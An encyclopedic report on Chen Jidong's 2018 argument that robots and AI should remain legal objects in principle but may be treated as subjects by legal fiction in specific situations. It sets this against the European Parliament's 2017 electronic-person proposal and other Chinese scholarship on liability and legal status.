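# Chen Jidong on whether robots and AI systems can hold legal personality

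## Legal personality and the European proposal of 2017

Legal personality is the status of a legal subject, which is anyone or anything that can hold rights and bear duties in its own name. A legal object is something that others own or use, like a car or a dog. The law has so far treated robots and other AI systems as objects. In 2017 and 2018, politicians in Europe and law professors in China argued over whether some of these systems should become legal subjects, largely because it was unclear who should pay when a machine that makes its own decisions hurts someone.

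Chen Jidong (陈吉栋) is a Chinese legal scholar who was at Shanghai University's law school when the university's journal published his article *论机器人的法律人格* ("The Legal Personality of Robots", 2018). He argued that AI should remain a legal object in principle, but that the law may treat it as a subject in specific situations. *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* (2026), an article about AI legislation, lists an author of the same name.

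### What a legal subject can do

When a company runs a warehouse, the company, rather than its shareholders, owns the building, leases the forklifts and employs the staff. The company can sue a customer who doesn't pay. A visitor hit by a falling pallet can sue the company, but can ordinarily collect only from what the company owns. The company's contracts stay in force even if all the shareholders sell their shares at once.

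A company has no body or mind, so people act for it. When a director signs a contract on its behalf, the signature legally counts as the company's own. So a legal subject need not be human or have every right that humans have, since a company can own land but can't marry.

A legal subject does not need good judgement either. A newborn baby, for example, can inherit a house. Chinese law distinguishes two capacities. Every natural person has capacity for civil rights (民事权利能力) from birth to death. Capacity for civil conduct (民事行为能力), the ability to make contracts and perform other legal acts oneself, comes later. Children under eight have no capacity for civil conduct, so their guardians act for them.

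When Chen wrote, the main statute on these questions was the General Provisions of Civil Law, which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed in March 2017. Article 2 lists three kinds of civil subject:

- Natural persons, meaning human beings.
- Legal persons, meaning organisations such as companies and foundations that hold property independently and answer for their debts with all of it.
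- Unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships and sole proprietorships. They deal with others in their own names, but if their property runs out, their founders or investors generally owe the rest.

The Civil Code replaced the General Provisions on 1 January 2021 and kept the same list of legal subjects, which are natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. A robot fits none of these categories because it is neither a human nor an organisation of humans. But the list had recently grown, since the opening definition in China's 1986 civil statute named only citizens and legal persons. Unincorporated organisations also show that a legislature can let an entity contract in its own name while keeping the people behind it liable. Anyone designing a legal status for robots would have to decide whether the people behind them should remain liable too.

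### What the European Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, has 68 numbered paragraphs and an annex. Most of it deals with subjects such as medical implants, jobs, road-traffic treaties and energy use, but the part that became famous is about liability.

Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out in the world without outside control. It called this autonomy "of a purely technological nature", so the argument does not depend on robots being conscious or having a will. Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less they resemble simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. Yet existing law does not allow a claim against the robot itself. A victim has to trace the damage to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, or rely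 on strict liability rules, which make someone liable without fault. A robot that learns from its own experience might do something that none of these people foresaw, and Parliament feared that nobody could then identify who owes compensation.

Product liability law left a gap, but probably a narrower one than Parliament suggested. Under a European directive of 1985, the producer of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the producer was not careless. Parliament fairly objected that the victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which is hard when the robot worked properly on leaving the factory and learned its dangerous behaviour later. But Parliament also described the directive as covering only manufacturing defects, whereas the directive treats any product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.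 A robot that can learn to run people over arguably fails that test on the day it is sold.

Parliament's second worry was that the traditional rules of contract did not fit machines, which had begun to choose trading partners, negotiate terms and conclude deals.

In paragraph 59 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, to study "all possible legal solutions". It named several:

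- Compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, with producers or owners taking out the cover, as already happens with cars.
- A compensation fund, whose purposes would go beyond paying for damage that no insurance covers. The Commission would have to decide between one fund for all smart robots and a fund for each category, and between a single fee at the time of sale and regular payments over the robot's lifetime.
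- Limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund, or who jointly insure the robot.
- A public register that would give each robot a number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors' names, and the limits of its liability for damage to property.
- "In the long run", a special legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

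That last idea is usually called electronic personhood. Parliament suggested that it might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, which would cover contracts as well as accidents.

Suppose a delivery robot that has learned its own routes knocks down a cyclist. Under the law of 2017, the cyclist looks for a defect in the product or a mistake by the operator. With compulsory insurance, an insurer pays. With a register and a fund, the cyclist uses the number on the robot's side to find the fund and claims from it. If the robot is an electronic person, the robot owes the money. But it has no wages or savings, so people must first provide whatever it pays, through premiums or contributions to a fund, and insurance and the fund already provide most of the compensation without personhood. Personhood adds a single debtor whom the victim can name without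 first working out which human was to blame. It could also leave the victim with fewer parties to claim from, if the law then released the manufacturer and the owner. Parliament did not specify whether they would stay liable alongside the robot.

Except in cases of damage to property, however, Parliament did not want to restrict the kind or amount of compensation merely because a non-human had caused the harm. On that principle, a contributor's limited liability could not leave an injured cyclist with less compensation than a human driver would have owed.

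The proposal was also narrower than the phrase "AI personhood" suggests. Parliament's working definition of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", meaning some kind of body. Share-trading programs and chatbots have no body, though both can do the sort of independent dealing that worried Parliament in its passage on contracts. Chen asked a broader question, about both robots and AI in general.

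Parliament did not commit itself very far to electronic persons. Three paragraphs before the list, it wrote that for the time being a human must answer for the damage, and that the longer someone trains a robot, the greater the trainer's responsibility should be. In the annex, which sets out what it wanted in the new law, Parliament recommended compulsory insurance and a fund to back it up, but the annex's passage on liability does not mention electronic persons.

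The resolution asked the Commission to propose a directive on robots and civil law, a request the EU treaties allow Parliament to make. It was not itself a law. The Commission could refuse, though it had to give reasons, as the Catholic medical federation FIAMC noted in *Robots*, a notice from when the text was still in committee.

### The open letter against electronic persons

A year later the Commission was preparing its first strategy paper on AI and robotics, and Nathalie Nevejans feared it would include electronic persons. Nevejans was a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, sat on the ethics committee of the French national research centre CNRS, and had published a 1,232-page treatise on the law and ethics of civil robots. In a message to colleagues that the technology fair SIDO Lyon (2018) put online, Nevejans described writing an open letter, modelled on one of Elon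 Musk's, "to fight against this drift". The message overstates the resolution by saying it proposed legal personality for robots, when the text lists personality as one option for study.

Nevejans wrote the letter in March 2018, according to a post on the RENFORCE Blog (2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it when Euronews (2018) reported on it in mid-April, though UP' Magazine put the number at 220. The signatories called the idea of an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

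One objection was technical. The signatories accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how much they teach themselves, as The Irish Times reported in *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They blamed science fiction and a few sensational press announcements for the distorted picture. Parliament had given them some grounds for this by opening its resolution with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. The objection challenges the premise of the whole proposal, because the liability gap mostly disappears if engineers can trace what a robot did back to a design choice or an operator's order. However, it was a judgement about the robots of 2018 and could go out of date as the machines improved.

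The signatories also warned, as Euronews reported, that legal personality for a robot could breach human rights law. That would be a serious problem if the electronic person were modelled on the human being, because a robot might then claim dignity or bodily integrity against the people it was built to serve. It is less of a problem for Parliament's proposal, which gave the electronic person only a duty to pay for damage, and companies have held property for centuries without acquiring a right to dignity.

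The signatories rejected the company as an alternative model because, in their view, a company always has natural persons behind it who represent and direct it, a point that UP' Magazine quoted from the letter. This objection is harder to answer. People decided what the warehouse company would do, and the law only treated their decisions as the company's. The whole reason for considering electronic persons was that no human had decided what the robot would do. A legislator could require every registered robot to have a human representative, but then it would be fair to ask why that human, or the firm that appointed them, shouldn't simply be liable.

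Critics suspected that electronic personhood would benefit owners and manufacturers. The Irish Times described it as moving responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. A manufacturer that could settle its liability with a fixed payment into a fund would have less reason to spend money on making its next model safer.

The signatories supported regulating robots but opposed making them electronic persons. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group that signed the letter, said it was meant to support a European legal instrument on robots. The Commission never proposed a status of electronic person.

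### Why the question was live in China

On 8 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, also raised the issue in its Development Plan on the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence. *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, cites the plan in its account of how Chinese AI rules moved from soft law to hard law. Most of the plan is about industry and research, but in a passage on legislation the State Council called for work on civil and criminal liability, for a system of tracing and accountability, and for clarifying the "legal subject" of AI (人工智能法律主体) and the related rights, duties and responsibilities.

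The Chinese phrase can mean either AI as a legal subject or the legal subjects involved in AI, so the government may have been asking whether machines should have legal personality, or only which people and firms are responsible for what. The surrounding words, on tracing and accountability, favour the second, more modest reading. But the first was also possible, and it gave scholars a government document to cite.

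In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The announcement worked very well as publicity but had little legal substance, since it left open what Sophia could own, whether it could sue, and who would pay if it caused damage. It may also have been one of the sensational announcements that the European signatories complained about a few months later. Taken literally, citizenship goes well beyond anything in the European resolution, because a citizen has claims on a state.

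In China, Sun Zhanli, a law professor at Guangdong University of Finance and Economics, discussed both the European "electronic person" and Sophia's citizenship in an article on the legal personality of intelligent robots, *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (2018). Sun put legal personality first among the legal problems that AI raises, ahead of driverless cars and the ownership of works that AI creates. Another article, *“电子人”法律主体论* (2018), in the journal *Oriental Law*, used the European term in its title and called for making electronic persons a new type of legal subject.

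In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019), a critique of AI legal scholarship, Liu Yanhong observed that work on AI in criminal law had grown explosively since 2017, and suggested that the policy signal from the State Council's plan was perhaps the reason. Liu thought much of the new work followed fashion and dealt with false problems. Chen's article appeared during this growth, on 15 May 2018, about a month after the European experts' letter made the news.

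## Chen's 2018 article: an object in principle, a subject by legal fiction

The Chinese subtitle of Chen's article translates as "a discussion based on doctrinal interpretation" (法释义学), which means answering a legal question by interpreting existing law rather than proposing new law. The English subtitle is "Legal Prospects of the Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence". Both fit, because Chen starts from the law as it stood in 2018 and ends with an idea that it did not contain. This section is based on the article's abstract, which summarizes the whole argument.

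Chen concedes that robots, and AI in general, are not subjects under existing law. But he points out that the range of civil subjects has been growing, and concludes that there is no technical legal obstacle to adding robots.

Chen is right about the technique, because legal status has rarely been all or nothing. Gruber, in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects*, describes legal capacity as developing gradually, through intermediate stages. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, mentions rivers, idols and ships among the things the law has at least arguably treated as persons. If a legislature can do this for a ship, it can do it for a robot, but the step establishes nothing more. Even the newest entry on China's list, the unincorporated organisation, consists of people, so the Chinese trend had not yet moved towards anything non-human.

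### Four foreign theories and one expensive order

Chen sorts the foreign views into two camps. According to object theory (客体说), robots are things, and the law should deal with them through product liability or by analogy with the rules on animals. According to subject theory (主体说), robots are or should be legal subjects, for example as agents of their users or as electronic persons.

An example helps to tell the four apart. Guo Shaofei, whose 2018 article called for electronic persons as a new type of subject, imagined a care robot that notices household supplies running low and orders more by itself. The goods are of good quality, but the user thinks they cost too much. Suppose the bill is 3,000 yuan (an invented figure) and the user has missed the seven-day period in which Chinese consumers can return most online purchases. Who is bound by the order, and who pays?

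Under product liability, the robot is a product, and its producer pays for harm caused by a defect. The European Union now treats even the most advanced AI systems as products, according to Pizzetti's *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025). Product liability deals with damage, so ordinary contract law governs the order. Contract law treats the robot as the user's tool, so the user is bound as if they had clicked the button themselves, and owes 3,000 yuan. China's legislature adopted much the same rule in August 2018, three months after Chen's article came out. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated information system binds the party who uses the system. The user could try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but buying good products at a high price is hardly a defect, unless the robot ignored a spending limit the user had set.

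The analogy with animals makes the keeper liable instead of the producer. Under Chinese tort law, the keeper of a dog generally pays when it bites someone, even if the keeper was not careless, because animals can do harm without anybody having made a mistake. That rule would suit a care robot that knocks over a visitor, but it does not explain how a robot could buy things for its owner. If a dog eats a butcher's sausages, the owner has to compensate the butcher but has not agreed to buy anything.

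The agency theory fits the shopping much better. In *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner (2018) proposes giving software just enough legal subjectivity to act as a representative. The software concludes the contract on its own authority but on behalf of the user, its principal, who is bound by it. This is a subject theory because a legal agent, unlike a tool or a messenger, makes the decision itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, uses the term "electronic agent" for programs that act without a person reviewing each step. But Guo notes that the term covers automatic devices such as cash machines and does not make them agents in law.

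If the user told the robot to keep the cupboards full, the order probably falls within its authority, and the user owes 3,000 yuan just as before. The result changes if the user had capped each order at 1,000 yuan, because the robot has then exceeded its authority. The user can refuse the contract unless the shop had good reason to believe that the robot was authorised. Under China's rules on unauthorised agency, a shop that acted in good faith can ask the agent to perform the contract or pay compensation, but here the agent is a robot with no money.

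Guo favours handling the order this way. If the robot is an object, Guo argues, the user bears all the consequences of its purchases, trusts it less and spends more effort supervising it, whereas agency rules would reduce these burdens. This is only partly convincing, because some of the burden would move from the user to the shop. When the user can refuse to pay, the shop carries the risk, and shops would soon want proof of what each robot is allowed to spend.

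An electronic person could go further and buy the supplies in its own name. The robot would then owe the 3,000 yuan, the shop would claim it from whatever fund backed the robot, and the user would owe the shop nothing. But the money in a household robot's fund would most likely come from the user, or else from the manufacturer, who could add the cost to the robot's price. Guo's version is less odd because the electronic person would act as the user's agent. The two subject theories can therefore overlap.

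### Chen's objections to both camps

Chen argues that the object theories cannot cope with how fast robots are developing and how intelligent they are becoming. This objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to accidents. The law holds keepers of animals liable because animals act on their own and are hard to predict. As a robot becomes more independent, it resembles an animal more in this respect, and the case for holding its keeper liable gets stronger.

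The complaint is stronger for contracts. The tool rule treats every order as the user's own decision, even if the user had little to do with it. This is natural when a machine reorders the same soap every month, but strained when it chooses the supplier, negotiates the price and decides to switch to a better brand. The rule can still work, and users who dislike it can set a limit on the machine's orders or buy things themselves.

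Chen objects that the subject theories overlook the fact that AI is still weak. The philosopher John Searle introduced the distinction between weak and strong AI in 1980. He used "weak" for AI as a tool for studying the mind and "strong" for the idea that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. In the Chinese legal debate, weak AI usually means AI that performs particular tasks without general intelligence or a will of its own. Guo, writing in the same months, also started from the premise that AI is still weak but drew the opposite conclusion. Guo argued that even weak AI can make some judgements and decisions within its programmed framework, and that this already sets it apart from traditional machinery.

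Chen's objection works against anyone who wants to give robots a legal status because they resemble humans. It has little force against Teubner, whose test is whether people have delegated decisions under uncertainty to the software, or against the European Parliament, which described robots' autonomy as purely technological. A company is a legal subject even though it has no intelligence of its own. At most, the weakness of AI shows that robots have no claim to personality for their own sake. Personality could still be useful to the people who deal with them.

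Chen draws on both camps by proposing that AI be treated as an object in principle and as a subject in specific situations. The exceptions rely on a legal fiction (拟制), a rule that treats something as if it were what it is not, for a stated purpose. He therefore does not accept electronic personhood as a general status, at least not yet. He wants the fiction partly as a foundation for responding to more capable AI and guiding its development. Chen would start using it while AI is weak, whereas Sun Zhanli, whose article appeared at about the same time, expected the law to treat robots first as tools and to reach fictional personality perhaps only in the age of strong AI.

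### How a partial fiction works

Chinese law contains a good example of a partial fiction, though Chen's abstract does not mention it and the comparison is this report's own. A natural person has capacity for civil rights only from birth, but Article 16 of the Civil Code deems a fetus to have that capacity where its inheritance, gifts or similar interests need protection. If the child is stillborn, the capacity never existed. The 2017 General Provisions contained the same rule, so it was in force when Chen wrote.

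Suppose a man dies without a will, leaving a pregnant wife and a young son, and his parents are already dead. His heirs are his wife, his son, and the unborn child, whose share the family must set aside. If the child is born alive, the child keeps the share. If not, the share goes back to the other heirs. The fetus has no general legal personality. The legislature knew that a fetus has not been born, but it attached some of the legal consequences of birth anyway, because otherwise a child would lose an inheritance by being born after the father's death.

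So a legislature can grant legal capacity for one purpose without granting it for any other. A similar rule for robots might leave a care robot as the user's property, which the user can sell or throw away, but deem it capable of acting as an agent when it buys household goods up to a certain sum.

But the comparison with the fetus is imperfect. Article 16 protects the fetus's own interests by giving it property without imposing obligations on it. The robot has no comparable interests, and the fiction would serve to protect the people around it, often by imposing obligations on the robot. The fetus is also expected to become a full legal subject within months, whereas Chen's robot would remain an object.

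A closer parallel is Schirmer's (2019) proposal, in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, to use partial legal capacity, a status that German law already gives to a company in the course of formation. Such a company can hire staff and conclude sales contracts, because it needs to do so to get started, but it lacks the capacities that legally require registration. Schirmer would treat autonomous systems as "sophisticated servants" and give them only the legal capacity that this function requires. A self-driving car takes its passenger somewhere, and a trading algorithm trades on someone else's account, so neither needs rights for purposes of its own.

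Schirmer also gives a reason for preferring partial capacity to full personality, and it supports Chen's caution. Once the law recognises something as a person, it is presumed to have the rights persons usually have, and lawmakers must justify every exclusion, such as denying a robot worker protection or constitutional rights. Schirmer calls this the "humanization trap". With partial capacity, whoever wants to give the robot a right must show that the robot's function requires it. This partly answers the human-rights worry in the European experts' open letter.

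Chen's fiction does not by itself determine who owes the 3,000 yuan. If the rule made the robot an agent with a spending limit of 5,000 yuan, the user would be bound to pay. If the limit were 1,000 yuan, the user could refuse, and the rule would have to name somebody else to bear the loss, perhaps the shop, the manufacturer or an insurer. Deeming the robot a subject therefore means writing such a rule and making these hard choices.

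### Whether interpretation can create a subject

That raises the question of who should write it. Chen says discussion in China should at this stage build on interpreting existing law. But on any ordinary reading, a care robot is not one of the statute's three kinds of civil subject.

Courts have sometimes recognised a new subject without waiting for the legislature. In 2001 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a civil-law partnership could have rights and debts of its own when it dealt with outsiders, although the German Civil Code did not treat it as a legal person. This is probably the best precedent for the ambitious reading of Chen's method. However, the partnership already had partners, a common purpose and assets, all of which a robot would lack. The court was also following commercial practice, because businesses had long dealt with partnerships as if they were single parties,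 and no such practice would support a robot's claim.

Interpretation can also settle narrower questions. In February 2016, as Guo recounts, the American road-safety regulator told Google in a letter that the system steering its self-driving cars could count as the "driver" under federal law. Google had asked how the federal vehicle safety standards applied to its cars, and the regulator answered by interpreting one word in those standards. That answer did not give the software a duty to pay anyone, so Guo reads too much into the letter by treating it as a precedent for making AI a legal subject.

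A Chinese court could take an equally modest approach to the care robot by applying the rules on the limits of an agent's authority to automated orders by analogy. A user who had set a spending cap that the shop could see would then not have to pay for an order that exceeded it. This would give the user the main benefit of the agency theory, and the court would not have to call the robot a subject, since it would only be applying the rules by analogy.

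The legislature would almost certainly have to act before a robot could owe debts in its own right. China's Legislation Law reserves the basic institutions of civil law to statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, and few things are more basic than who can have rights. The deeming rule for fetuses also came from a statute, in 2017. According to *Approaches for Dealing with the Natural Person in the Chinese Legal System*, Chinese judges struggled to find plausible grounds for deciding cases about the unborn when they had no rules to go on, and legislatures responded only recently.

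Others who wrote about AI in 2018 were more direct about this. In *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护*, an article on copyright in robots' creations, Hainan University law professor Shi Guanbin proposed that legislation create a fictional personality for robots. China was still drafting its Civil Code, so there was an opportunity to do this. Wang Liming, a prominent civil-law scholar, argued in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* (2018) that the code should respond to AI and leave room for new technologies to develop.

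Chen may be using interpretation only to establish the starting point, that AI is an object, and leaving the exceptions to the legislature. This reading avoids the problem and makes the argument consistent. But it also makes the most distinctive part of the argument a proposal for new law, which needs practical justification like any other new law. The Chinese subtitle would then describe only the first half of the argument.

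### Which situations, and whose money

In the article's abstract, Chen mentions "specific situations" (特定情形) but does not list them. Sun thought that robots might first become subjects of particular rights such as copyright, with the benefits going in effect to the public domain. Schirmer suggests contract formation and even criminal law. These uses are so different that a fiction suited to one may be useless for another.

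Teubner's test would at least limit legal status to software that pursues goals and makes decisions nobody can predict, and to which people have delegated such decisions. A vending machine would fail, while a care robot that chooses among brands and suppliers might pass. But Teubner does not think that giving legal status to an individual machine always works. If the robot's order depends on a shop's pricing algorithm, which reacts to the algorithms of rival shops, it may be impossible to say which of them produced the 3,000-yuan bill, and a legal fiction attached to a single robot would not help much. For networks like this, Teubner proposes making a risk pool liable instead of trying to identify a responsible actor.

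Another objection is that a robot has nothing to pay with. "It doesn't have money, it doesn't feel sorry if it kills a human," Professor Mik, a critic of robot personhood, told the Chinese University Bulletin (2021). Mik would have the owner pay and take out extra insurance. The same problem arose in later European discussion of electronic personality, and Mocanu quotes the objection that "civil liability is a property liability, requiring its bearer to have assets". In China, Chen Simin and Cai Chang also counted the lack of independent property against AI in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定* (2024).

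Shi's 2018 answer to this was that owners would buy compulsory insurance for their robots and hold, on the robots' behalf, any earnings from the robots' creative work or labour. If a robot caused harm, the insurance would pay first and the earnings would cover the rest. In *人工智能民事主体资格论* (2019), Shi compared the insurance money to a company's registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit when they set it up. The comparison is apt because a new company also has no money until someone provides it. However, Shi conceded that existing law could still handle the problems AI was causing and that making AI a legal subject was not urgent.

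The scheme could work for a visitor with a broken hip, but it does much less for the shop. Liability insurance covers harm to other people, and an insurer would not normally pay for groceries that somebody thought too expensive. The care robot probably has no earnings, unless its owner rents it out. So if the robot itself owed the 3,000 yuan, the shop might well get nothing.

The fiction is therefore most practical when the robot acts as an agent, because the user pays for what the agent does within its authority and the robot needs no money of its own. When the robot is supposed to be the debtor, the legislature has to set up a fund or an insurance scheme, and the fiction adds little to it, as with Parliament's electronic person.

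A later proposal, *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024), uses the fiction to get around the robot's lack of money. It would deem an AI system a person with limited capacity for civil conduct, the category for children of eight and over, and put it under a guardian. Under the rules for children, a guardian must generally approve any contract beyond the child's age and understanding, so if the user were the guardian, the user could refuse the 3,000-yuan order. If a child injures someone, the compensation comes first from any property the child has, and the guardian pays the rest. A victim could then receive compensation even if the robot had no money, but the person paying would usually be the one who would have paid if the robot had remained an object.

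Each such arrangement needs supporting rules. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (2024), which defends the fiction approach, calls for rules on how an AI subject comes into existence and ends, who supervises it, what property it has and how it bears liability, along with measures for prevention and relief. Much of this resembles a company statute. A fiction for household shopping could do without most of these rules, but if the legislature kept adding situations, it would need more of them, and the exceptions could eventually amount to the general status that Chen had rejected.

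## Chinese scholars for and against legal status for AI

Chinese scholars in the debate agreed with Chen's starting point, that existing law treats AI as an object. They disagreed about whether the law should change, which machines a change should cover, and who would then pay for any damage those machines caused.

### Proposals for a new legal person

Guo Shaofei wanted AI to have the general legal status that Chen did not endorse. Guo defined an electronic person as a machine or system that is built with electronic technology, has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. Guo thought "robot" was the wrong name because AI need not have a mechanical body, and "artificial person" was too broad because companies are also artificial. Guo's proposal therefore covers autonomous software without a body, which the European Parliament's definition left out. But it excludes automatic share-trading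 systems, because Guo thought they only followed preset steps and had no autonomy.

Guo also argued from history, noting that the law has at times treated animals and lifeless things as subjects. This shows that the law can recognize new kinds of subjects, but not that AI should be one. Guo's modern precedents are weaker. One is Paro, a robot seal that keeps elderly people company, which was entered in a Japanese family register in 2010 with its inventor listed as the father. Guo took this as a degree of official recognition, but like Sophia's citizenship, it leaves open what the robot could own or owe.

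The people behind an electronic person would still be liable for harm it causes, but only indirectly and to a reduced extent, which is meant to encourage the industry. Someone else would have to cover the rest of the damages.

In 2019, Shi Guanbin focused more on answering objections than on arguing for a new law. Some opponents said that a legal subject needs human reason and feeling. Shi replied that the law already counts people without any capacity for civil conduct as subjects, although it is hard to find reason and feeling in all of them. Others feared that legal status for machines would degrade human beings. Shi replied that companies have always been tools for making money, and that making them legal persons has not lowered anyone's standing as a human. In Shi's view, a robot could likewise hold limited rights while its owner kept full ownership of it.

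Shi saw no urgent need to give AI legal status, because courts could protect a robot's poem or picture by treating it as the work of the humans who used the program, and product liability or special insurance could cover harm caused by self-driving cars. In Shi's view, legal status was one option among several, and the choice depended on which best served human interests.

Shi and Chen agreed that nothing in legal technique prevented the law from giving AI legal personality. They disagreed about when to do it and what the legal fiction was for. Chen wanted it partly to prepare for more capable AI, whereas Shi thought legal scholars should keep to the weak AI that existed. Shi wrote that if machines ever became able to think independently, human law could not govern them, and drafting rules for them would be foolish.

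### Objections from will and dignity

In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (2019), Feng Jie, a lecturer at Tianjin University of Commerce, gave the most careful argument against legal status for AI. Feng set two conditions for being a legal subject. The first, a factual condition, is that the entity can understand rights and duties and act on them. The second, a policy condition, is that the law has good reason to give the entity that standing. Slaves met the first condition, but the law of the time denied them legal standing.

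Feng Jie answered the apparent counterexample of companies much as the European signatories had, by arguing that a company's will comes from the people who act for it. With a robot, the relation is reversed, because the robot acts and the law attributes its actions to a human. A company is therefore a poor precedent for a robot, which is closer to an animal.

Feng Jie compares robots to a chimpanzee that stops stealing bananas because its keeper hits it. The chimpanzee has learned that it can't take the banana, but not that it shouldn't. Feng Jie thinks robots are in the same position, since an algorithm connects actions with permissions and penalties but contains no "ought". Feng Jie also wrote that a program assisting judges could match similar cases without recognising why a fact mattered in law. This part of the argument has dated, because chatbots now routinely explain why facts matter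 in law. It is hard to see what test would show whether they understand the "ought" or only describe it well.

Babies are a bigger problem for the theory, because a newborn doesn't know what it ought to do either, yet it is a legal subject. If a company can rely on its directors' will, and a baby on its guardians', the first condition alone doesn't rule out a legislature appointing a guardian for a robot. The case against legal status then rests on policy, where Feng Jie's arguments about money are stronger.

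Feng Jie also ruled out any halfway status. In Feng's view, an entity either is a legal subject or it isn't, and the law can decide how many rights to give it only once it is one. Taken strictly, this principle would exclude Chen's legal fiction, but the Chinese rule on unborn children is already an exception to it.

Xie Zhengshan (2020), in *对机器人“法律人格论”的质疑*, also questioned legal personality for robots and discussed it together with civil liability for the harm they cause.

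Later arguments against legal status rely more on human dignity. Chen Simin and Cai Chang argued in 2024 that recognising AI as a civil subject would tend to undermine the central position of human beings and go against the humanist spirit of civil law. They also made the more practical point that AI can be copied. If a firm runs ten thousand copies of one program, it is unclear whether a customer is dealing with one legal subject or ten thousand. A register could settle the number, but only by an arbitrary rule, and the firm could still delete a copy that had debts and start another.

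Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, drew on Kant's view that a person is an end in itself and never merely a means. On this view, the "tool-like personality" that some Chinese scholars had proposed for robots is a contradiction in terms. They argue that AI can't have dignity because it exists to serve human purposes, and that granting it dignity would diminish ours.

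This is a serious objection to treating a machine as a moral equal, but it applies much less to a machine that is allowed to place orders within a budget. Li and colleagues accept that legislation creates a company's legal capacity, and that the law can grant it and take it away. They distinguish companies from AI because there are always people in a company. But a household robot has an owner, and a legal fiction that included the owner might satisfy them, or at least make their objection harder to state.

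AI's lack of a will also doesn't seem to decide the matter for Li and colleagues. They deny status to today's AI because it has no self-awareness and can't set its own goals, but they would deny it equal personality even if it became self-aware, because it would still be a tool.

### Chen and the middle positions

Sun Zhanli expected AI to move from tool to holder of particular rights to fictional person, depending on how far it escaped human control. Sun's example of the middle stage was Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot whose poems came out as a book in 2017. Microsoft had also posted its poems online under 27 pen names, and readers hadn't noticed that the poet was a machine. Tests such as Turing's, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation, might help decide which machines qualified for the last stage.

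Another compromise was to give AI a limited legal personality immediately. According to Sun Zhanli, Yuan Zeng argued in 2017 that AI can act independently but has only a limited ability to bear the consequences, so its legal personality should also be limited and backed by compulsory insurance. In 2020, in the same Shanghai University journal that had published Chen, Yuan argued that neither simply granting nor simply denying AI legal personality met practical needs. Chen also rejected both options, but limited the situations in which AI would have legal personality, whereas Yuan limited what that personality would include.

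Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018), in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格*, used a legal fiction, as Chen did, but drew a different conclusion from the statutes. They observed that the General Provisions of Civil Law had no provision on AI, so they called for legislation to create an independent fictional personality, with a register modelled on the company register. Human rights would take priority, and the proposal was partly meant to keep AI from becoming a subject above humans.

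Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (2022), in *人工智能体私法人格制度构设*, called their version a "technical person". It would exist once registered and could take part in property dealings but not in family law matters. They thought Guo's electronic person was too broad because it covered autonomous software as well as machines.

By 2024 some proposals had become more ambitious. Sun Na proposed treating AI as a person of limited capacity under a guardian, and justified this by generative AI's progress towards general intelligence. Sun's evidence included AI's distinctive abilities to think and understand, and the growth in models' parameters (the adjustable values inside them) towards the scale of the human brain. The parameter count is a poor reason for legal status, because size doesn't determine what a system can be trusted to do or who should pay when it fails. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探*, from the same year,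 instead appeals to human interests to justify treating AI as a supervised fictional subject. It argues that the law has always created new subjects by analogy with human beings and for human benefit, and that AI can fit this pattern as long as its status stays within limits.

In practice, Yang Lixin belongs with the opponents of legal personality for AI, although Yang's term for the status of robots, "artificial quasi-human personality" (人工类人格), sounds like a compromise. Shi explains that a robot with this status is still an object because it has no human body or brain. Yang and Fanaei (2023) reached the same result in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law*. They held that a natural person needs a body and brain, an independent will and the ability to play a role in society. They found that robots lack the biological elements, and recommended product liability.

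Chen belongs in the middle group, but no one else in it combined the same three features. His legal fiction could be used while AI was still weak, it would apply only in particular situations, and he presented it as growing out of existing law. Sun Zhanli also proposed status for particular purposes, but only after AI had advanced. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei also wanted a fiction early on, but as an independent personality created by the legislature. Sun Na came close to Chen's method by borrowing an existing legal category, but applied it to AI agents in general. The limit to particular situations is the most valuable of the three features, because lawmakers could try the fiction where it might be useful without deciding about other situations. The reliance on existing law is the weakest, since a new legal subject would almost certainly need a statute.

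Chen's own position may also have changed. In 2019 he and Peng Chengxin published an article on what to consider in deciding whether AI should have legal personality. According to Shi, they criticized both the subject theory and the object theory, and proposed testing whether the AI had a capacity for will, meaning that it could create new algorithms by itself or break free of its existing ones, and whether it had property. There might also be a formal requirement such as registration. Few systems of 2019 could have passed the first two tests, so on this account Chen had come closer to the scholars who wanted to wait.

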